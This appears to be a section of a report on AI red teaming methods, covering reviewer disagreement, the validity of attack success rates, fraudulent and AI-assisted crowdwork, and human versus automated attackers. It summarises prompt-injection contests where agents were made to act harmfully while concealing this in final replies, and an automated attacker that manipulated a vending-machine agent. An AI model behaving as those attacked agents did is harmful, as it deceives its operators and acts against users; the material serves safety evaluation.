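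### Error, missing knowledge and values

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they lack the knowledge to judge an answer, or because they have different views about what is acceptable. The best public data for studying these disagreements is DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). The main part has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 Americans, while most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. The researchers later dropped 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

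A trust and safety specialist also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The specialists and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Random mistakes would not normally lean so far in one direction. Majority voting could explain some of the imbalance, since a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe still counts as safe. Aroyo and colleagues don't claim to have separated sincere differences of opinion from errors and badly designed questions.

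In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in the same data. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model trained on the specialists' labels.

Some raters had called a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot replied safely. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so this was an error that better training could fix. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The specialists had labelled those replies safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough. The company would have to decide and add the answer to the instructions,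 as the manager in the invented example did when she added a line about warnings.

More training doesn't help reviewers who can't check the content. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could judge answers about making bombs or methamphetamine. Wan and colleagues found that a programmer can tell whether a piece of code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Reviewers who all lack the same knowledge can agree on a wrong judgment, and no measure of agreement will reveal the error.

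Differences in values are harder to find, and researchers often look for them by comparing demographic groups. Oesterling and colleagues trained models on the majority label within each group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College graduates and people with less education disagreed about a reply that suggested tea for a cough. With only 350 conversations and many possible rules, some of these patterns may be due to chance. The researchers warn against using them to predict what any individual will think.

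Other evidence suggests that demographics explain only a small part of the disagreement about safety. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some characteristics matter more than others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement among the DICES ratings (0.24 on a scale similar to kappa) but only a weak link between ratings and demographics. In a separate set of toxic language ratings, agreement was about as low (0.27), but the link was strong, especially with age. A company that balances its reviewers by age and race may still miss the differences that matter for its own test.

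### When the experts disagree

Hiring experts can supply knowledge that reviewers lack, but experts can disagree too. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers about mental health from four chatbots, on eight factors. Although the psychiatrists used the same instructions and a calibrated scoring guide, their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum.

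The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a company would most like a clear answer. On one factor their agreement was worse than chance, and some raters consistently scored answers higher than others did, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for rating the same answer differently: one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged in conversation, and the third gave more weight to culture.

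Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. Reliability scores also tend to fall when the items being rated are similar, so the figures would have been lower if most of the answers were reasonably good. But the consistent gaps and the interviews are good evidence that the disagreement came from more than carelessness.

Clinicians in other studies have agreed much more closely. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) covers VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, and their agreement after correction for chance was 0.77. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an earlier round in which clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. Those percentages aren't corrected for chance, so comparing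 them with the later figure doesn't show how much agreement improved. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, agreement among three clinicians was 0.55. Two calibration sessions had helped them apply the criteria, but they still disagreed about when a criterion was relevant.

The psychiatrist study and VERA-MH used different material, scales and measures, so the first doesn't show that expert judgement of suicide risk is hopeless, and the second doesn't show that a good scoring guide solves the problem. Clinicians using a guide can also agree because its writers have already decided which approach they should reward.

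### Average, ask an expert or report the split

Averaging or voting works well for slips of attention. If three reviewers each make an independent mistake on 10% of transcripts, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. It doesn't work if most of them have misread the instructions, because they outvote the person who understood. In that case, the company needs to correct the instructions and have people judge the affected transcripts again. Before counting votes, the company should also remove labels from people who aren't trying.

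If a question has a factual answer that ordinary reviewers can't know, an expert should decide it. When three laypeople vote on whether a chemical procedure would work, the result is still a guess. The expert needs a narrow question, such as whether the steps would produce the substance. Whether a chatbot should discuss the substance at all is a question of company policy rather than chemistry.

When competent people understand the rule and still disagree, the company should report the split. Majority votes and averages can both hide it. If 40% of reviewers consider each of 100 replies harmful, a majority vote gives a failure rate of zero. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a score neither of them gave. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that keep the separate judgements.

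The company still has to decide what its model will do. It could treat a reply as a failure if a third of reviewers object, or if any reviewer from the group it insults objects. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, to flag more of the replies those groups consider harmful. Their method can only add reasons to call a reply unsafe, so it protects minorities who see harm that others miss but doesn't help people who think the majority is too strict. A filter built that way would probably refuse more harmless requests.

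Telling these cases apart takes some investigation. Asking reviewers to explain every label is expensive, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. A cheaper test is to clarify the rule and have the same reviewers judge the disputed transcripts again. If most of the disagreement disappears, the rule was probably the problem.

### Comparing success rates

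A company with perfectly consistent reviewers could still draw a false conclusion by comparing its attack success rate with someone else's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate is an estimate of how likely attacks are to succeed for a particular set of harmful goals, under particular conditions and by a particular definition of success. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable things and both measure them accurately.

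Studies often fail the first condition by counting attempts differently. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, while an established method succeeded on 31%. But the researchers picked the most promising of 392 answers per request for the new method and used a single answer for the established one. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also collected 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests, with no attack method, from another Llama 2 model. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

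A success rate can also mislead when the requests don't clearly violate the policy being tested. The 160 requests came from the same earlier study, and each was meant to violate a chatbot provider's policies, but one merely asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy and seven borderline. Yet the earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

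Even with identical requests and attempts, a judge can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. The rate it reports will on average be:

reported rate = true rate × share of real successes it catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts

Suppose attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. False alarms distort the results even more when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 4%, a judge that catches every success but wrongly counts 5%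 of failures produces a reported rate of nearly 9%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A developer can still compare its old and new models fairly if it plans ahead. It should use the same requests and number of attempts for both, assign testers at random, as Anthropic did in 2022, and hide from reviewers which model they are judging. People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model separately to estimate its error rates. The developer can then correct each reported success rate by subtracting the share of failures wrongly counted as successes, then dividing by the share of successes correctly counted minus that same share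 of failures. In the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 50%. The correction depends on accurate human labels, so it works better for bomb recipes than for advice to someone who is suicidal.

An imperfect judge can still detect very large differences. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight judging programs scored the second attack method as more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points, even though their results differed on which model was weaker. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results under more than one judge, which would at least show readers when a ranking depends on the choice of judge.

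Some findings are useful without a rate. If a chemist confirms that a model gave a tester working instructions for making a poison, the company knows it has a problem to fix, even if it doesn't know how often the model would do this.

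## How careless, repeated and fraudulent work is detected

Even when reviewers judge every transcript correctly, the results can mislead a company if many of the transcripts come from one person repeating one idea. Ganguli and colleagues report that some crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project repeatedly asked for an insulting term for a given target, starting with a given letter, and changed only the target and the letter. With 40 targets and 26 letters, a worker could produce 1,040 attacks this way.

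The roughly 15% of participants who made about 80% of the attacks weren't necessarily the people using templates. A prolific worker may be very good at the job, and Ganguli and colleagues estimated that some of theirs were particularly effective. But even talented people have habits, so the company probably learns less from their hundredth attack than from their first.

### Why volume misleads

Statisticians measure this problem with the design effect, which is how many times larger a sample has to be because some of its members resemble each other. When everyone makes the same number of attacks, the formula is:

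design effect = 1 + (attacks per person − 1) × within-person correlation

The correlation is 0 when two attacks by the same person are no more alike in their results than two by different people. It is 1 when all of a person's attacks get the same result. Suppose 50 people make 40 attacks each and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.2, or 8.8, so the 2,000 attacks give as much information about the average success rate as about 227 independent ones. If 35% of them succeed, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 if the attacks were independent.

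Collecting more attacks from the same people adds little information. If the 50 workers made 400 attacks each, their 20,000 attacks would be as informative as about 248 independent ones. Five hundred people making four attacks each would produce only 2,000, but these would be as informative as 1,250 independent ones.

The 0.2 is an assumption. The loss is greater when a few people do most of the work, as they did at Anthropic. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences in skill by giving each worker a separate baseline (a random intercept) in their statistical model.

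The design effect matters when a company is estimating averages. If it only wants to know which failures exist, it can learn a lot from one inventive person, and should count different failures rather than attacks.

### Types of bad work

Other kinds of bad work distort the results in different ways:

- **Near-duplicate attacks** make one failure look common.
- **Minimal effort**, such as a single lazy message, makes a model look safer than it is. Random clicking adds noise to the labels.
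- **Exaggerated success** makes a model look more dangerous than it is.
- **AI-written submissions** replace a person's ideas or judgement with a model's.
- **Shared or false accounts** make one person look like several and let banned workers return.
- **False credentials** turn a layperson's guess into an expert opinion.

Some workers also damage the data on purpose. Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor for several AI companies in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The contractor sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That is probably right for one person. If honest workers pick the better answer 80% of the time, and people who always pick the worse one make 5% of all choices, the share of correct choices falls to 76%.

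### Checking labels

The simplest check is to mix in items from a golden dataset, whose answers the team already trusts. This catches people who click at random or have misread the instructions, but careful workers can also fail by bad luck. Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no items and need eight correct answers to stay. Fifty of them guess, and the other 950 work carefully and get 90% right on average. About 47 guessers fail, but so do about 67 careful workers. A first failure is therefore a good reason to review someone's other work, but not to dismiss them.

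Known-answer items also penalise a worker who is right when the team is wrong, so they work best on cases where no sensible person would dispute the answer. They stop working once people share the answers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a Business Insider review of 85 Scale AI documents, which contained internal instructions and training data and were open to anyone with the link. Anyone with the link to such a document could also have read any test answers in it.

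When nobody knows the right answer, the company can give the same item to several people and look for workers who rarely agree with the rest. This finds people who click at random, but it also flags careful workers who disagree with the majority, and honest disagreement is common in safety ratings.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better way to use overlapping labels. Their method estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together:

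1. Take the majority answer to each item as a first guess.
2. Compare each worker's labels with those guesses, to estimate how often the worker catches a real success and how often they report a false one.
3. Calculate the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose 20% of attacks succeed. Reviewer A catches 90% of successes and wrongly reports 5% of failures as successes, while B and C each catch 60% of successes and wrongly report 30% of failures. A marks an attack as a success, and B and C mark it as a failure. The chance that an attack succeeds and gets these three labels is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0288. The chance that it fails and gets them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0196. The chance that this attack succeeded is therefore 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196), or roughly 60%, although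 two of the three reviewers marked it as a failure.

With enough honest workers to compare against, the method can even use labels from someone who reliably picks the wrong answer, because it in effect reverses them. This makes those labels more useful to the company than labels from someone who clicks at random.

The method assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If B and C both paste their transcripts into the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, and the calculation may treat their agreement as accuracy and A's correct answers as errors. It also assumes that every item has one right answer, so it can give too little weight to a person whose values differ from everyone else's.

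*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a score for detecting workers who use language models to cheat. It extends peer prediction, which scores people by how much their answers reveal about other people's answers, by counting only the information a language model could not supply. The researchers report that the score detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. But an honest worker who agrees with the model might score badly, and the researchers want to refine the method to separate cheating from useful collaboration with AI.

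### Checking attacks

An original attack has no known answer to check it against, so companies need other checks. One is a similarity search, which compares submissions with each other. A basic measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. If two twelve-word attacks come from the same template and differ in only two words, they share 10 of 14 distinct words and score 0.71. Workers can evade this check by rephrasing, so a company can also use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

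Similarity search wrongly flags testers who repeat themselves for a good reason. A tester who sends the same message about eight demographic groups is making a fair comparison, and a program that deletes near-duplicates would ruin that comparison. It is safer to group similar attacks and have a person decide whether to count them once or keep them all.

The company can also replay a successful attack several times to see whether the result was a fluke. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five replays in a row, so a company that required one of the five to succeed would discard most of these findings and might accuse honest testers of exaggerating. Reducing that chance to about 5% would take 29 replays. Yet a failure that appears one time in ten is serious in a product with millions of users. Long conversations are harder to replay because the model's first answer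 may change and the tester's next message may no longer fit.

A second person can catch nonsense and exaggerated ratings that software misses, but has to read the whole conversation. Ganguli and colleagues could also check attackers' ratings with less work, by comparing them with a preference model's scores for how harmful the chatbot's answers were. The scores tended to follow the ratings but varied widely among attacks with the same rating. A mismatch can help reviewers choose which transcripts to reread, but it doesn't show that the worker lied. If a company relied on such scores alone, it would be most unfair to attackers who found new kinds of harm, which the preference model may not recognise.

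### How common undisclosed AI use is

Anthropic ran its project before ChatGPT existed and found most of its attackers on the Mechanical Turk marketplace. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers there used a language model for a summarising task.

Later estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave a five-minute survey about drones to about 50 Americans on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected that 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants had used AI.

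The researchers had no proof of AI use in individual cases. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text into every open question, or who admitted using AI. These rules could wrongly flag someone who drafts their own answers in another program, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some may have been working together or using several accounts, although people in one household or office can also share an address. If one person holds ten accounts, a design-effect calculation counts them as ten people and overstates how much the company has learned.

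*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they are better at spotting AI or because they have run more studies. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

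None of these studies measured AI use among red teamers. It could be less common among them, because many chatbots would refuse to write an attack.

### Why it matters who wrote an attack

A company that hires many people to attack a model is paying partly for the differences between them. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI answers were longer than the others and covered a median of four themes instead of one. But they were also more alike, averaging 0.535 on a measure of similar meaning, compared with 0.347 for the other answers. A reviewer who read the answers one at a time might well prefer the AI-written ones and wouldn't notice how similar they were. The company could also have generated AI-written attacks itself with automated red teaming, and would then have known that AI wrote them.

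AI suggestions can also bias people's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Those who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Scoring the model against those labels raised its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. If red-team reviewers secretly use AI suggestions, a company may conclude that its automated judge agrees well with people when those people have been copying a similar judge.

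### Why detectors are unreliable

AI detectors look for features typical of model-written text, but people sometimes write that way too, and cheats can reword a model's output. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that detectors get much worse on reworded text and unfamiliar material, and that text written partly by a person is even harder to detect. Short texts, such as attacks of one or two sentences, are also hard to classify.

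Cox obtained instructions for contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. The instructions forbid any AI detector because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers instead look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, so that cheats can't learn what to hide. This also makes it hard for someone wrongly accused to defend themselves.

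Completion time is a doubtful sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with just over six for everyone else, but the difference could be due to chance. Human judgement did better. Of the people whom their two raters suspected, 80% had also triggered the copying rules or admitted using AI. Xu and Malkin expect human judgement to work only until workers try harder to hide their AI use.

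A simple comprehension question, which is a traditional check, also still had some value. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed it, compared with 91% of other participants, although the leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think some of the suspected users had AI write their written answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions.

Preventing AI use is difficult too. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of using AI, and 29.4% of the responses were poor, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. On Prolific, they asked 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. But they had suspected only four of the 50 they hadn't asked, so the difference could be due to chance.

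Despite the weak evidence, workers can lose their pay or jobs. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed said that people on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it. Mercor, which employed two of his sources, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. One contractor said "tons" of people, among thousands, were being caught, but nobody has published a rate.

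### Quality failures at vendors

The most detailed public account of bad work at a vendor is a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. It covers Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. According to internal documents, contractors submitted large amounts of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and AI-written reasoning.

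Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some returned after a ban by using a VPN to hide their location. A former manager said nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients required, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing workers from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would have punished honest people there too. Supervisors were also advised to use ZeroGPT, the kind of detector that the OpenAI instructions now forbid.

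Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had "clear safeguards" that removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents show that spam entered Scale's system but not how much of it reached Google.

Stricter identity checks would make it harder for banned workers to return, but they can also intrude on other workers' privacy. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries in October 2026 about data collection on Outlier, a Scale platform. Scale rejected the allegations, and regulators have not found that it did anything wrong.

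*Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reports later criticism of Scale's data from several unnamed sources, who said that researchers at TBD Labs, part of Meta, considered the data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed the account. Responding to a competitor's criticism, Scale claimed that its data quality metrics were "at record highs", according to Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*.

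No vendor appears to have published an independently audited error rate. A developer can estimate a vendor's error rate by paying a second vendor to redo a random sample of the work, and by adding items with known answers that the first vendor has never seen.

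## What human testers find compared with automated ones

Even honest, careful testers miss failures, and different people miss different ones. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues informally tested the models that Anthropic's crowdworkers had been attacking, and found that one type of model would produce offensive material during role-play. None of the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks had exposed this, although 7,871 targeted that type. The crowdworkers also hadn't asked for harmful code.

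Anthropic's staff found a class of failure that its crowdworkers missed in nearly 39,000 paid attacks, but this doesn't prove that staff are better testers. Their tests were informal, with no published count of attempts, and they might have missed much of what the crowd found. They also knew how the models worked and had no reason to hurry, whereas Anthropic paid most of the crowdworkers by the task.

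### What a fair comparison needs

Human and automated testers work so differently that comparing them is harder than comparing two groups of people. For a fair comparison, both have to attack the same version of a model with the same safeguards switched on, and the same judge has to decide which attacks succeeded. RedTWIZ, an automated attacker, entered a 2025 tournament in which both a software tool and human judges could award points. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports that the tool approved most of the system's accepted attacks. The human judges accepted 85, the most for any entrant, but none against one of the five target models. A study that judged automated attacks with software and human attacks with people could easily favour the automated ones.

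It is difficult to give human and automated testers equal budgets. A program can make hundreds of attempts while a person drafts a few messages, so equal time favours software, while an equal number of attempts usually favours people. For a company choosing between them, equal spending is probably the most useful standard. Access matters too, because an attacker who can see the target's replies and revise a draft has a large advantage over one who can't.

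The researchers should also count the kinds of failure found separately from the number of successful attempts. If people and software each find ten kinds, the company needs to know whether both found the same ten.

### What people find in public contests

Public contests have produced the largest sets of human attacks on recent models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attacks made an agent break its rules, and every model did so repeatedly.

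A later Gray Swan contest covered only prompt injection, or hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Contestants usually had to make the agent do something harmful without its final reply revealing it. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

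The organisers got these results cheaply. Prizes came to about $4.60 per success in the later contest, which awarded $40,000 in total, and about $2.80 in the earlier one. These figures leave out the cost of running the contests and the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Contestants in the later contest could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks and succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A study that compared people's attempts with a program's final submissions would understate people's success rate by a factor of four.

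The number of successes is also a poor measure of how many weaknesses the contestants found. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed letter counted as new, and some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The researchers suspect that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, which could mean contestants kept finding new weaknesses or kept reusing what worked.

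### People and software against the same targets

Human testers did better than automated ones in direct comparisons published in 2024 and 2025, and much worse in one from 2026. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Scale AI, tested models with published defences against jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared contestants with an automated search that used a model to keep rewriting its most promising attacks. The 2026 result is for GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI announced it in *GPT-Red* (2026), and *GPT-Red* by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gives the technical details.

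| Study | Task | People | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 240 harmful requests, three defences | Up to three testers per request, 30 minutes each | Six methods combined, one message per attack | People ahead by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 29 prompt-injection scenarios | A contest with over 500 entrants, results pooled | One search, up to 800 queries per scenario | People 100%, software 69% |
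| OpenAI, 2026 | Prompt-injection scenarios from the later Gray Swan contest, against GPT-5.1 | Attacks written by red teamers | GPT-Red, which could test drafts on the target | People 13%, software 84% |

In the Scale AI study, human testers could send a model several messages, while each automated attack had to work in one. About 92% of the successful human attacks on the 240 requests took more than one message, so the study partly compares conversations with single messages. The automated side also had an advantage, because two of its six methods could use the models' internal workings. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison, and Scale AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human red teaming.

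Scale's study is more convincing as evidence that automated tests can rank defences wrongly. It also tested a fourth defence, Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Cygnet had withstood automated attacks better than one of the other three defences, but Scale's human testers found it easier to break than that same defence, succeeding on 70.4% of the requests.

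Of all the defences, the testers succeeded least often against a model trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology. Most had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. The testers' success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated methods combined.

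The 2025 comparison is the fairest of the three, because people and software faced the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. But the human success rate of 100% means that at least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the software had only one run at each. The software would probably have done better with more tries. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in about 90% of scenarios on average. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others.

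Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software. A company could therefore reasonably prefer the software to one randomly chosen contestant, but still prefer a large group of contestants to a single run of the software. Nasr and colleagues note that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The contest also gave higher scores for shorter attacks, which may have led some people to spend time shortening an attack that already worked.

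GPT-Red's 71-point lead is much larger, but the conditions were less equal. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target and see the results, sometimes including how likely the target had been to produce each word. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks, and considerably better when it could. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to make use of such tests, did better still. Access to the target therefore explains part of the lead, though contestants in the original contest could also see replies and revise.

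The human figure of 13% is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues started from a dataset of attacks that people had already written, removed each one and had a model write a replacement. The contest covered 13 models, and if some of the human attacks were written for models other than GPT-5.1, the 13% partly measures how well those attacks carry over to it. OpenAI's announcement also calls the figures shares of scenarios, while the paper describes an average attack success rate, which could be a different measure. GPT-Red is probably better than most contestants at this task, but the gap between 84% and 13% is not a reliable estimate of how much better.

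None of these studies counted how many distinct kinds of failure human and automated testers each found, and other evidence is scattered. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their automated search. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack, but Zou and colleagues had already listed what looks like a closely related attack among the strategies of their 2025 contestants. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not produce.

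### What developers now give to each

OpenAI uses GPT-Red to write attacks for training new models and to test how well those models resist them. The company still calls human red teaming "a critical part of our safety work", and plans to continue it along with testing by outside organisations. GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and requests that break content rules, so people are probably hardest to replace in those areas.

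People also decide what GPT-Red should try to do. In one test, OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, and gave it three goals that a dishonest customer might have: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red found ways to achieve all three on the real machine.

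Other developers are still paying for public contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty with other laboratories and has entered its model Beam as a target. Companies might sponsor contests for publicity or other reasons, but they would have less reason to continue if software already found everything the contestants did.

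### How well the case for automation holds up

The best argument for automation is that it allows many attempts. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of success, as the average attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 did, it takes 139 independent attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, which is tedious to do by hand but easy to automate. But a program's attempts are rarely independent, and the search that Nasr and colleagues used mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

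Software can also write new attacks for each new version of a model. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none worked, but new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. If OpenAI had relied only on the saved human attacks, it would have missed the remaining weakness. Human testers might have found it with new attacks too, but OpenAI would have had to organise another contest.

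This advantage shrinks when the task is unfamiliar. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on and 29% on other kinds. An untrained model succeeded 34% and 21% of the time, so training helped far less with unfamiliar goals. Rewarding the attacker for variety sometimes helped but also made some training runs collapse. These were small models, and GPT-Red did well in scenarios it had not trained on, though those scenarios still involved prompt injection, the main subject of its training.

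Automated testing can be expensive too. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it used for the final reinforcement-learning stage of its recent main models, and has not published the cost. If the run cost $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same money would have bought about 2.6 to 3.3 million attacks at Anthropic's 2022 Mechanical Turk rates. Most of those attacks would have been worse than GPT-Red's, but a company without OpenAI's resources may find a contest better value.

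A program that repeats a test exactly may still get a different result. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attempts by language models to break into the same vulnerable computer system. One model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. Another did so in 56%, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs and so explored more of the system. The researchers recommend at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. The success rates may not apply to tests of chatbots, but the advice to repeat tests probably does.

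Automation would also spare people from inventing harmful requests, which matters because Korean participants reported distress after 45 minutes of red teaming. But people would still have to read some of the results. If a program makes 100,000 attacks and people check 1% of them, they have to read 1,000 conversations. Their work may be more upsetting than before if the software passes on only the worst cases.

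### Whether automation makes testers worse

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, worry that heavy automation will erode testers' skill and their say over the work. They base this on content moderation, which social media companies automated partly to save money. Moderators came under pressure to work faster without more support. Some of the software also flagged harmless posts, which gave moderators extra work and distracted them from harmful ones.

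The same could happen to red teamers who mostly check what a program has found. They would get less practice at inventing attacks and fewer chances to follow their own suspicions. Beginners might suffer most, because software takes over the easy attacks they would have learned on.

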